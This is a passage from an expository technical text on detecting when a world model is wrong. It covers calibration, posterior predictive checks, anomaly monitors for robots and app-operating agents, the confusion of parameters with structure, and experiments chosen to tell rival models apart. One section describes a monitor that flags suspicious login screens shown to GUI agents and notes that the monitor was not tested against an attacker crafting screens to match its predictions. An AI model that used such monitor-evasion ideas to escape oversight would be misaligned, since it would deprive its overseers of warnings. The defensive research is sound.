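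Passing these tests is weaker evidence for a model than failing them is against it. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) warns that ordinary correlations miss some curved relationships. For instance, if a room is colder than predicted at low and high heater settings but warmer than predicted in between, the correlation between error and setting can be zero. Models with too many parameters also often pass.

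### Calibration and simulated records

A model that predicts probabilities is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, about a quarter of the outcomes to which it gives a 25% chance should occur. A calibrated model can still be wrong in particular situations if its errors cancel overall. If the agent on the windy line moves left and right equally often, it slips on 5% of its moves to the right and 45% of its moves to the left. Overall, it slips on 25% of its moves, which is the middle of the model's range.

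The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, also fails to detect this fault. It is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. For a constant forecast of 25%, the score averages 0.1875 on the windy line, the same as it would if the forecast were right for every move. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) describes a monitor that tracks the average of such scores during operation. Kurečka and colleagues found that bets based only on these scores could not detect the wind when the two directions were equally common. Separate averages for each action would reveal the wind.

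Posterior predictive checks allow more freedom in what to compare. They come from Bayesian statistics, which describes uncertainty about parameters as a probability distribution. The posterior is that distribution after taking the data into account.

1. Draw a set of parameter values from the posterior.
2. Use the model with these values to simulate a record as long as the real one.
3. Calculate a summary T of both records, such as the number of times the errors change sign.
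4. Repeat many times, and count how often T is at least as large for the simulated record as for the real one.

The fraction of simulated records y_rep whose test statistic T is at least as large as that of the real record y estimates p = P(T(y_rep) ≥ T(y) | y). A value near 0 or 1 means that the real record has a feature the model rarely produces.

If a fit to 200 readings from the room with the window can adjust the size of the noise as well as the loss rate, the best fit raises the noise from 0.2 to about 1.02 degrees to account for the one-degree errors. The simulated errors then have the same average and spread as the real ones, but they change sign about 100 times, give or take 7, while the real errors change sign nine times.

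The widened noise also makes the model's intervals poorly calibrated. Its 50% intervals contain only about 6% of the readings, while its 95% intervals contain practically all of them. Checking intervals of several widths reveals the problem, whereas checking only the 95% intervals might make the model look merely cautious.

The usefulness of a check depends on which summary of the data it compares. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) offers no general rule for choosing one, but recommends checks that a model would probably fail if it were wrong about what its users most need to know. Using the same data to fit and check a model makes the check too lenient. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) lists remedies, including holding back part of the data and splitting it. Passing a check does not establish that the posterior is correct.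 *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) notes that a procedure might pass perfectly while wrongly reporting complete certainty about the best-fitting parameters.

### One step ahead or many

A one-step prediction starts from the latest reading, so earlier errors do not carry over. In a many-step prediction, the model continues from its own output. The draught puts the prediction off by 0.1 degrees after one step and by 1 − 0.9ⁿ degrees after n steps, or 0.81 degrees after 16. The noise also adds up, to a standard deviation of 0.45 degrees after 16 steps, so the average error is then about 1.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.5 after one step.

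However, the long prediction does not provide more evidence of the draught, because the sum of the 16 one-step errors averages 2 standard deviations. It does show how far off a 16-step plan would be, and it can expose models that do well one step ahead only because little changes in a step. In a room that warms by a hundredth of a degree per step, predicting "no change" is nearly perfect each time but useless for planning a night's heating.

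Long predictions also make monitoring harder. The agent has to wait 16 steps to check a 16-step prediction in full. Successive predictions overlap, so their errors are correlated even when the model is right, and a test that assumes independent errors will raise too many false alarms.

### Monitors for robots and screens

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, tested a monitor based on many-step predictions. They used DreamerV3, a program that trains a neural world model together with a policy. The world model is normally not used after training, but they kept it running while the policy controlled a robot. At every step it predicted the next 16 observations, and the monitor later averaged the absolute differences between these and the real ones. The model also predicted the policy's future actions, so the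 error could grow if the robot acted differently than predicted.

Researchers tested how prediction error responds to sudden physical changes. In simulation, they raised gravity by 50% under a walking figure, tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow and pushed a lunar lander whose model received only images. They also hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick. The error rose visibly in every case. In a simulated version of the quadcopter test, it rose from below 0.25 to a peak above 0.5.

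The robot arm shows why the error needs scaling. After the elbow fault, the average error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. But it had peaked at about 1.5 earlier in the same run, while the healthy arm was picking up a ball. Any fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would have raised a false alarm during the pick-up. Dividing the error by its normal level for each phase of the task might avoid this.

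Domberg and Schildbach do not report a false-alarm rate. In some other tests, they could not distinguish the change from noise by looking at the overall error, although it was often visible in individual variables. Averaging over many sensors can hide a fault that affects only one.

In *Right Screen, Wrong Transition*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a one-step monitor for agents that operate apps and websites. The monitor has to take the agent's action into account, because a login screen is normal after a tap on "Sign in" but suspicious after a tap on "View order". Their world model learned from 1.85 million recorded transitions. It predicts the numbers that an encoder network would produce from the next screen, rather than drawing the screen itself. The monitor compares these with the numbers for the real screen, using cosine similarity.

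The main test used 222 screens with prompts for login details. Each screen appeared once after the action that led to it and once after an unrelated action, so the screen alone was not enough to determine whether the action had led to it. The monitor reached an AUC of 0.987 and took 17 milliseconds per decision. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a general-purpose model that was shown both screens and the action, reached 0.995. Two world models that draw or write out the next screen reached 0.885 and 0.870, and each took more than 90 seconds per decision.

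The size of the error did not show whether a surprise was harmful. It distinguished suspicious login screens from equally misplaced but harmless screens with an AUC of 0.513, barely better than guessing. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples, using both the direction of the error and the action, reached 0.953. All the faults were real screens moved to the wrong place, and the study did not test the monitor against an attacker who designs a screen to match its prediction.

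More elaborate scores do not always work better. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) compared several scores on recordings from PushT, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block. Each sample covered 3.2 seconds, contained 32 transitions, and included only the pusher's position and the position it was told to reach. The comparison used 700 normal samples and 5,250 altered ones, made for instance by delaying part of the path or reversing a series of commands. Five neural networks predicted each next position, and the simplest score was the largest one-step difference between their average prediction and the recorded position.

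| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Largest one-step transition error | 0.982 |
| The same error, scaled by disagreement among the networks | 0.972 |
| Largest of several scores, including the scaled error | 0.957 |
| Disagreement among the networks alone | 0.828 |
| Unusual changes in position alone | 0.592 |

Taking the largest of several scores did worse than using the transition error alone. An extra score, Or suggests, can raise the result for a normal sample more than for an altered one. The test also favoured transition error, because every alteration changed only the positions or only the commands. A fault that changed both consistently might be much harder to find.

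The study scores 600 normal samples and sets the alarm threshold at the 571st lowest score, so about 5% of those samples exceed it. It does not report how often new normal samples would trigger a false alarm. Its tests use recorded sequences in place of plans that a robot has proposed but not yet carried out, so they do not show how well the scores would detect a fault during operation.

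## Telling a wrong parameter from a wrong structure

When a monitor detects that a model no longer fits, either a parameter or a structural assumption may be wrong. Suppose a room is colder than the model predicted. If someone has removed insulation from the walls, the agent can refit the heat-loss rate and keep using the model. But if someone keeps opening a window that the model leaves out, refitting produces another wrong rate, which can hide the fault for a while.

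### A machine with friction

O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, illustrates the problem with a machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is y = bx, where b is the machine's efficiency. The real machine loses some work to friction, and the loss grows with effort:

y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

At very low effort, the losses vanish and the machine does 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, so the true value of b is 0.65. O'Hagan distinguishes physical parameters like this one, which have a true value that people may want to know, from tuning parameters, which only make a model fit better.

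The table shows least-squares estimates of b from noisy readings spread evenly over three ranges of effort, with standard errors in brackets.

| Number of readings | Effort 0.1 to 2 | Effort 0.1 to 4 | Effort 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
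| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

In the middle column, the estimate is 3 standard errors from the true value after 11 readings and 6.6 after 91, so more data makes the wrong answer look more certain. The one estimate close to the true value, 0.656, is close by luck, and further readings move it away again.

The least-squares formula explains these numbers. For a line through the origin it gives b = Σxy / Σx². Without noise, the machine's work is y = r(x)x, where r(x) = 0.65/(1 + 0.05x) is its actual efficiency at effort x. Therefore

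b = Σx²r(x) / Σx²,

which is an average of the actual efficiencies, with high efforts counting most. The efficiency is 0.59 at effort 2, 0.54 at effort 4 and 0.50 at effort 6, so each range has its own best value of b, and all of them are below 0.65.

If the model had the right form, the estimates in all three columns would converge to the same value. An agent can therefore look for a structural fault by fitting the model separately to different ranges and comparing the estimates. With 91 readings in each range, the estimates in the first and last columns differ by 0.083, almost four times the standard error of the difference. With 11 readings in each range, they differ by 0.016, a quarter of the standard error, which is no evidence of a fault.

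The prediction errors are harder to interpret because the line's misfit is smaller than the noise. Between efforts 0.1 and 4, the best line is never more than 0.1 from the real curve, while the standard errors imply noise of about 0.25 in each reading. O'Hagan notes that it takes a lot of data to see any curvature even in this very simple machine.

An estimate can also change because the parameter itself has changed, as when a machine wears and loses efficiency. A false structure makes the estimate depend on which efforts the readings cover, but wear changes it over time even at the same efforts. To tell the two apart, the agent can repeat the efforts from an earlier record. If the old estimate returns, wear does not explain the change.

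O'Hagan's second example shows how a wrong structure affects forecasts. An object in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. The model has roughly the right shape but the wrong formula. Fitted to 91 readings from the first unit of time, it predicts a peak temperature of 19.4, with a standard error of 1.6, but the real peak is 12.2. Fitting it to readings up to time 4 brings the prediction to 11.9, but the standard error shrinks to 0.08, so the real peak is still about four standard errors away. The longer range of readings also worsens the estimate of the initial heating rate from 10.6 to 12.8, when the true value is 10.

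### A term for what the model leaves out

In 2001 Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed adding the model discrepancy to the equation as an unknown function δ(x). For the machine this gives

y = bx + δ(x) + noise.

They described δ by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar values. Before any data arrive, positive and negative discrepancies are equally likely under this distribution, and large ones are improbable. The agent then estimates b and δ together.

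However, the data cannot separate the two. For any b at all, the discrepancy

δ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x) − bx

reproduces the real machine exactly. At effort 4 the machine does 2.17 units of work. The model can reach that total as 2.60 − 0.43 with b = 0.65, as 2.26 − 0.09 with b = 0.565, or as 4.00 − 1.83 with b = 1. Even unlimited readings would reveal only the total at each effort, so b is not identifiable.

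Adding δ removes the false confidence. O'Hagan found that the estimate of b became much less certain and no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed the true value. This is because the prior assumption about δ favours small discrepancies centred on zero, while the real discrepancy at b = 0.65 is negative at every effort. A lower b needs less correction, so the estimate shifts towards lower values.

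Prediction requires only the total, bx + δ(x). Predictions at effort 1.5, in the middle of the data, therefore improve with every reading, although b remains uncertain. At effort 6, with readings only up to 4, more readings in that range do not help because none of them shows what δ does beyond 4. Far from the data, the Gaussian process returns to an average of zero, leaving only bx. At effort 20, the real machine does 6.5 units of work, but the model predicts 11.3 with a b of 0.565. With the true b, it would predict 13, which is even further off, because it would still lack the friction.

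### Knowledge about the discrepancy

Knowledge of friction can help separate b from δ where the data cannot. A machine loses nothing to friction at rest, a negligible amount at very low effort, and more as effort increases. O'Hagan expressed this by requiring that δ and its slope both be zero at zero effort, and that the slope be negative at efforts 0.5 and 1.5. The real curve's slope at zero effort is b + δ′(0), so setting δ′(0) = 0 makes b equal to that slope. This makes b identifiable in principle, because enough readings at low effort would reveal the slope.

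Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied the machine in detail in *Learning about Physical Parameters* and recovered the true b only when they made realistic assumptions about the discrepancy. Allowing for a discrepancy without those assumptions was enough to predict correctly within the range of the data. Extrapolating beyond that range requires still more knowledge, because the predictions depend on how friction behaves at efforts nobody has tried.

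*Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) describes how to get some of this knowledge from the model itself. The method is to vary things the model normally holds fixed, run it many times, and record how far the results shift and spread. The discrepancy found this way is called internal discrepancy. In the heated room, an agent might let the loss rate vary around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.02. That variation changes the next predicted temperature by about 0.2 degrees when it is 10 degrees colder outside than inside, and by about 0.6 degrees when it is 30 degrees colder. A fixed margin of error would not capture this dependence on the weather, though Goldstein and colleagues consider even a fixed margin far better than ignoring discrepancy.

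External discrepancy is all the model error that such experiments cannot reveal, including error from causes nobody has thought of. An agent that varies the loss rate, for example, will not discover the window. To assess external discrepancy, Goldstein and colleagues rely on modellers' judgement of how a better model would differ from the present one. In one example they cite, researchers added a notional compartment to a model of Atlantic Ocean circulation to represent flows the original left out, and looked at how much the results would change.

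### Why Bayesian updating gives no warning

An agent can also keep many candidate models and let the data choose among them. Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that candidate gave to the new observation, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved what happens if every candidate is false. Under fairly general conditions, the probability concentrates on the candidate or candidates θ with the smallest value of

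K(θ) = E[log(p(y) / p_θ(y))],

where p is the true distribution of the observations, p_θ is the distribution the candidate predicts, and E is the average over the true distribution. K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly a candidate predicts on average. It is zero if the predicted probabilities are exactly right. The agent ends up nearly certain of the least bad candidate, however bad that one is.

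The probabilities give no warning of a wrong structure because they depend only on how the candidates compare. On average, n observations change the logarithm of the ratio between two candidates' probabilities by n times the difference between their values of K. If every candidate predicted worse by the same amount, the ratios would stay the same. For the machine, with noise of 0.25 and efforts from 0.1 to 4, 31 readings typically favour b = 0.565 over the true value by about 20,000 to one. In the room with the unrecorded window, an agent that considers only constant loss rates becomes almost certain that the rate is 0.2, although the true rate is never 0.2.

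The least bad candidate depends on the situations that produced the data, which is why the machine has a different best b for each range. An agent partly chooses those situations, and in some systems its own behaviour can keep confirming a false model.

Calculating more exactly does not help an agent tell whether its model's structure is wrong. *Sequential Bayesian parameter–state estimation in dynamical systems with noisy and incomplete observations* (Wang and Gorodetsky, 2025) presents a fast method for updating a model's parameters and hidden state after each reading, and proves a limit on how far the result can be from the exact Bayesian answer for the assumed model. That limit can be small even if the model is false. To find out whether all the candidate models are wrong, the agent has to compare the best one's predictions with observations.

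### A procedure for a system in operation

Two recent engineering designs include such comparisons. Ladnik (2026), in *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization*, uses a simulated quadcopter and lunar lander to test a controller that re-estimates its own model. Mertens and Denil (2025), in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, work with a digital twin, a model that engineers keep up to date with one particular machine, here a small crane. Both designs call for trying new parameter values before reconsidering the structure. Together they suggest the following procedure.

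1. Confirm that the error persists. Ladnik's controller makes a cheap one-step check all the time and collects a further window of data if the errors stay outside their limits. A single noisy reading therefore does not trigger a refit.
2. Refit the parameters, keeping the structure. Meanwhile the machine runs under a controller known to be safe. Recent data count more than old data, which could hide a change.
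3. Test the refitted model on fresh data that played no part in the fit.
4. If it passes, compare the new estimates with those from other periods and operating conditions.
5. If it fails, or if the estimates disagree, look for signs of a structural error.
6. If the signs remain, stop refitting and enter a safe mode, for example by switching to the fallback controller or restricting what the machine may do.

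The table lists the main signs, with other explanations that the agent should rule out.

| Sign | Example in the heated room | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors stay large on fresh data after refitting | Someone opens and shuts the window, and every prediction is a degree out | A faulty thermometer, or a fitting procedure that stopped too early |
| Errors depend on the state, the action or earlier errors | The room is colder than predicted only when the heater is above setting 4 | Something else that tends to happen at high settings |
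| A parameter ends up at its bound | The estimated heating per unit sticks at the lowest value allowed | Bounds that are too narrow |
| Estimates change with the window of data | The loss rate is 0.12 in one month and 0.2 in another | A real change in the walls, or too little data |

In the third example, the heater again adds only two degrees per step at any setting above 4. Suppose the agent has readings from settings 6, 8 and 10, and already knows the loss rate. The best-fitting value for the heater's effect is 0.24 degrees per unit of setting. If the agent relies on the heater's specifications and allows only values between 0.4 and 0.6, the estimate is 0.4, the lowest value allowed.

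Ladnik warns that an agent usually cannot prove a structural fault from a short record. The signs of a fault also don't identify its cause, which might be a delay, an outside force or a motor that does not respond in proportion to its command. Estimates also shift when the data vary too little to separate one parameter from another, so the agent should judge any difference between estimates against their standard errors.

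Mertens and Denil tested their method on a laboratory crane about a tenth the size of a real one. They set each alarm threshold at the largest error seen in ten normal runs. To imitate worn bearings, they then set the model's top speed 2% to 20% above what the crane could reach. A standard measure, the root-mean-square error, detected the fault from the cart's speed once the difference reached 5%, and from its position at 10%. Some other measures missed even large differences, although all of them had worked in a simulated test with a different fault.

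The next task was to recover the real top speed, 0.282 metres per second, by refitting. Estimates averaged 0.294 (standard deviation 0.024) when the search started from the top speed of the planned movement, and 0.279 (standard deviation 0.010) when it started from 90% of that speed. If a search stops at a poor value, the resulting misfit can look like a structural fault, so it is worth trying several starting values before concluding that the structure is wrong.

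Mertens and Denil use a simpler rule than Ladnik. They treat a change as one of parameters if refitting restores the match, and as one of structure if it does not. The machine with friction shows how this rule can fail. Suppose it has been running at efforts between 0.1 and 2 and then moves to efforts between 2 and 6. Refitting lowers b from 0.605 to 0.529 and leaves a misfit smaller than the noise, so the agent wrongly concludes that the machine has become less efficient. Comparing estimates across operating conditions, as in step 4, could expose the mistake.

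Neither design searches for a new structure. Ladnik's controller could only switch to another model from a set that people have already validated, and Mertens and Denil call the search a harder challenge. The tests in both papers don't show how well the signs work on a structural fault. The crane's fault was a changed parameter, and in Ladnik's three simulations the model had the right form but some wrong numbers. Mertens and Denil also assume that nobody can experiment on a crane in use, so their design can't choose actions for which rival structures predict different results.

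### A network that predicts orbits

Most neural networks have no parameter with a physical meaning, so an agent cannot watch for one that drifts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) instead tested how a network handled a new task. They trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions of the next position in solar systems it had not seen accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² above 0.9999).

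Good predictions of orbits do not require Newton's law. Johannes Kepler described orbits accurately as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that relied on Newton's law should easily learn to report this force. They fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it further on a smaller dataset, to predict forces in our solar system from 1% of the true values. The predictions were poor.

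They also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. Then they applied it to five new samples of solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that matches a set of numbers, to find the law its answers implied. Like the estimates of b, the law changed with each sample. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

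Something similar happened in networks trained on the board game Othello. One fine-tuned to reconstruct the board from a list of moves often got the board wrong but the set of legal next moves right. It seemed to rely on only as much of the state as it needed to predict the next move.

### Replies to the orbit experiment

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace the failure to how Vafa and colleagues encoded the network's data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own symbol, so the network had to learn which symbols stood for neighbouring places. It learned this only roughly, as the best linear readout of position from its codes for the symbols had an R² of 0.86. A network without accurate distances cannot calculate a force that depends on distance.

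Liu and colleagues trained new networks on simpler orbits, with coordinates given as ordinary numbers. What a network learned depended on how many past positions it received as input. With 100 positions, a linear readout recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9). Two positions are enough for Newton's law because they give the planet's location and velocity.

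The network with the longer memory also predicted better, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the smallest prediction error would therefore favour Kepler's structure over Newton's. The difference would matter if conditions changed. For example, a spacecraft that fires its engine leaves its old ellipse, but the law of gravity still holds. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would work better in such unfamiliar cases.

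Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that fine-tuning damaged the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network, estimating the force from its internal activity with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum. On 50 unfamiliar test sets, these estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for the same probe applied to the raw inputs and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance. The fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, which may have encouraged shortcuts.

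Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested several networks on a simulated supernova, and all of them predicted it badly. Linear probes found almost no trace of the gas's energy, with correlations of about 0.2 at best, but full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71 because the network learned the answer during the test. The evidence for Newton's law in the orbit network is also incomplete, since symbolic regression from the probe produced a formula with a 1/r² term and an unexplained remainder.

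A probe can find information in a network that the network does not use to predict. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, trained a network to predict the next state of a pendulum and could read the pendulum's energy from the network's activity with an R² of 1.00. They then overwrote the part of the activity that encoded energy with the value from a different state. The prediction hardly changed, and its change correlated at −0.01 with the change in energy. When they repeated the edit with a readout of the pendulum's highest point, which does depend on energy, the correlation was 0.97.

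The probe results therefore suggest that the orbit network contained information about force, but not that it used this information to predict orbits. The original experiment shows that the network did not apply Newton's law after fine-tuning, but does not rule out that the network had learned something about force. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) still cites the experiment as evidence that networks often fail to learn the real mechanism behind what they predict.

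### Agents that succeed with a wrong model

An agent can also do its task well when its world model is wrong. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studies agents that turn each observation into an internal state and predict how that state will change. The paper calls such a model faithful if the predicted next state matches the one the agent encodes after taking the action, and if different states of the world have different internal states. Without the second condition, a model that gave every situation the same internal state would count as faithful, because its predictions would always be correct.

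Researchers tested DreamerV3 and two other designs, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up and balancing a pole on a moving cart. None of the models was faithful. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions became inaccurate after a few steps. The problem was worse for models that learned from images, partly because they estimated velocities badly.

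To find out how these agents succeeded, the researchers removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that choose actions and estimate rewards, and planned with its world model alone. The agent did about as well as before on tasks where the model predicted well. Its reward fell sharply on the pendulum and cart tasks with images, where the model's predictions were close to useless and the removed parts had been making up for them. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, rewards and the accuracy of 30-step predictions were essentially uncorrelated across tasks (correlation −0.11).

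The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not rule this out, because the model recovered from an agent's choices need not be the one it was built to plan with. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the missing knowledge may lie in the parts of the agent that choose actions and estimate rewards. If so, an agent that used its built-in model to plan for a new goal would plan without that knowledge.

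## Choosing actions that expose a wrong model

Some faults in a model never show up in ordinary use, because the agent's usual actions don't bring them out. Take a rival to the model of the heated room, in which the heater gives no extra heat above setting 3:

T_next = T + 0.5 min(u, 3) − 0.1(T − T_out) + noise.

At settings up to 3, the two models are the same equation. With 20 degrees indoors, 10 outdoors and the heater at 2, both predict 20. Any given reading is equally probable under both models, so an agent that starts with even odds still has even odds after a million readings. One trial at setting 5 is far more useful, because the original model predicts 21.5 degrees and the rival 20.5, a difference of 1.0 degree, or five times the noise. If the agent picks the model whose prediction is closer to the reading, it will be wrong only 0.6% of the time. At setting 3.5 the predictions differ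 by only 0.25 degrees, and the agent would need 16 trials to distinguish the models equally well.

The old readings at low settings cannot separate the two models, but they still matter because they prevent the agent from keeping the original one by refitting it. If the agent lowered the heating rate from 0.5 to 0.3, the original model would predict 20.5 at setting 5, but it would also predict 19.6 at setting 2, where the readings average 20.

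### Two rules for choosing an experiment

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that experimenters measure the value of an experiment by how much uncertainty it should remove. For an agent choosing between models, the expected information gain of an action u is

I(u) = H(M) − E[H(M | y)],

where H(M) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m) is the agent's uncertainty about which model m is right, and H(M | y) is what remains after a reading y. The average E runs over the readings that the candidate models predict, weighted by their current probabilities. With two equally likely models the uncertainty is one bit, so no experiment can gain more than that.

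The other standard rule chooses the action for which the models' predictions ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ differ most:

u* = argmax (ŷ₁(u) − ŷ₂(u))².

Anthony Atkinson and Valerii Fedorov developed a version of it in 1975. The table compares the rules in the heated room, starting from 20 degrees indoors and 10 outdoors.

| Heater setting | Original predicts | Rival predicts | Difference, in standard deviations of the noise | Expected information gain |
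|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 4 | 21.0 | 20.5 | 2.5 | 0.64 bits |
| 5 | 21.5 | 20.5 | 5 | 0.98 bits |
| 10 | 24.0 | 20.5 | 17.5 | 1.00 bits |

Setting 10 scores highest by far under the disagreement rule, but under the information rule, going beyond setting 5 adds almost nothing. The difference matters if 24 degrees would do harm. But disagreement is easier to calculate, because the agent only has to simulate each model once per action. Murphy's model-discovery agent, for instance, uses a measure of disagreement to approximate information gain.

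An agent also has to decide what to learn about. Switching the heater off on a cold night measures the room's heat loss rate well, but it can't distinguish the two models because both predict the same cooling. An agent that only tried to refine its parameter estimates could repeat that experiment indefinitely without testing the form of the heating term.

### When every candidate lacks the same cause

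Neither room model has a variable for the window. Comparing the room when people are at home with the room when it is empty might reveal that someone keeps opening a window. But both models predict no difference, so both rules give the experiment a score of zero and the agent has no reason to run it.

An experiment chosen for another reason may still reveal the missing cause. Murphy's agent would then prompt its language model for new structures, but these can also be wrong. In one simulated chemical reaction, the true rate kept rising with the concentration of an ingredient. After 15 experiments, Murphy's agent had settled on a law in which the rate levels off. The law's error was 0.115, more than twice the benchmark's passing limit of 0.05.

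A false model also distorts the scores of experiments on which the candidates do disagree. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, point out that the assumed model enters the calculation of information gain twice, because it determines both which readings the agent expects and what it would conclude from each. An experiment can therefore look very informative under the model but reveal little in reality. *Active Learning of Model Discrepancy with Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) recommends recalculating the gain from real measurements where possible.

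Abdulsamad and colleagues treat the choice of experiment as a game against an opponent who can alter the assumed probabilities by a limited amount. The best experiment is the one with the highest gain in the worst case. The agent should also update more cautiously, by raising the probability of each observation to a power α between 0 and 1. In the heated room, a reading of exactly 20.5 at setting 5 normally favours the rival by about 270,000 to one. With α = 0.5, the ratio falls to about 500 to one. The agent has to choose α in advance, based on how far it trusts its model. This protects it from overconfidence but doesn't lead it to check the window.

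### Driving two models apart

When an agent can vary its input from moment to moment, the timing of the changes can reveal as much as their size. Pagnier, Tyloo and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-loop Framework to Discriminate Models Using Optimal Control*, search for the whole input signal u(t) that best separates two models. The signal maximises

J(u) = ∫₀ᵀ [‖y₁(t) − y₂(t)‖² − C(u)] dt,

where y₁ and y₂ are the models' predicted outputs, T is the length of the experiment and C(u) is a penalty on extreme inputs. The scheme runs in a loop.

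1. Apply a simple starting signal to the real system and record the response.
2. Fit the parameters of both models to the record.
3. Calculate the signal that maximises J for the fitted models. An extra term rewards signals that differ from the last five.
4. Apply the new signal and compare the response with both predictions.
5. Return to step 2, unless one model predicts within a set tolerance and its parameters have stopped changing. If both models pass, keep the simpler one. If neither has passed after a fixed number of rounds, report that the test was inconclusive.

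The researchers tried this on opsins, proteins that let current into a cell when light falls on them. Three published models give the protein three, four or six internal states. In a simulation where the three-state model was the true one, a plain pulse of light could not distinguish it from the four-state model, which had enough parameters to reproduce the response. After several rounds of designed signals, the four-state model could no longer match the responses.

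The result was less clear when the six-state model generated the data. Its average error was 0.718, compared with 0.725 for the four-state model, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

An input that exposes one wrong model may not expose another. In living cells, the four-state model outperformed the six-state model in one experiment and the three-state model in another. But with the signals designed for the second comparison, the four-state and six-state models predicted about equally well.

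Pagnier and colleagues have no general proof that the loop finds the most accurate candidate, and a bad starting guess for the parameters can lead it to a wrong result. They suggest occasionally adding a random signal, in case some parameter matters only under an unusual input. This might also reveal a cause missing from the model.

### Answering "none of the modelled faults"

*Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian, 2025) studies a machine that may have one of several known faults, or a fault that nobody has modelled. In one example, the machine has two controls, and a fault halves the effect of the second. If the operator never uses the second control, the healthy and faulty machines behave identically, however much data the operator collects.

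One method chooses inputs that separate the candidate models by scoring each input with the geometric mean of the squared gaps between every pair of predictions, scaled by the noise. An ordinary average can be high even when two models make the same prediction. Suppose one action leads three models to predict 0, 0 and 4 standard deviations, and another leads them to predict 0, 2 and 4. The squared gaps are 0, 16 and 16 for the first action and 4, 4 and 16 for the second. The ordinary average is higher for the first action (10.7 versus 8), although that action cannot separate the first two models. The geometric mean is higher for the second action (6.3 versus 0).

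After each measurement, the method discards any candidate whose recent errors are larger or smaller than its noise would explain, then updates the probabilities of the rest with Bayes' rule. If no candidate survives, the method resets all of them to equal probability and keeps collecting data, because a run of unlikely measurements can eliminate the true one. The method names a fault only when that fault's probability passes 95%. If no fault reaches that threshold by the end of the test, the method returns "NULL", which can mean that the fault is not on the list or that the evidence was insufficient.

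In simulations of two connected water tanks, one fault in five was missing from the list. The full method's failure rate approached zero as it used longer stretches of data. Without the reset, the rate levelled off at 4%. When the step that discards candidates was also removed, it levelled off at 20%, because Bayes' rule then always ended up selecting a listed fault. On a simulated Mars satellite, the normal steering commands left more than 45% of cases wrong, while the chosen inputs quickly reduced failures. Halving the strength of the available inputs made the results worse.

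The method's guarantee assumes that an unlisted fault produces data that fit none of the candidates. The method would still misidentify an unlisted fault as a listed one if the two produced very similar data.

### What a test costs

Every action an agent takes both steers the system and produces information about it, and the best action for one purpose may be poor for the other. A thermostat that keeps a room at exactly 20 degrees with the heater at setting 2 controls the temperature perfectly but learns nothing about settings above 3. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict in a series of papers on "dual control" that began in 1960. Solving the problem exactly requires planning over everything the agent might learn, which is feasible only for very small systems, so practical controllers use approximations, such as adding a reward for information to the usual control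 objective.

Sometimes one action can both test the models and help heat the room to its target. When the room is at 20 degrees, testing setting 5 may overheat it. When the room is at 18 degrees and it is 10 degrees outdoors, the original model predicts that the same setting will bring the room to 19.7, and the rival predicts 18.7. Either way the room moves towards its target, and the predictions are one degree apart, so the reading can distinguish the models.

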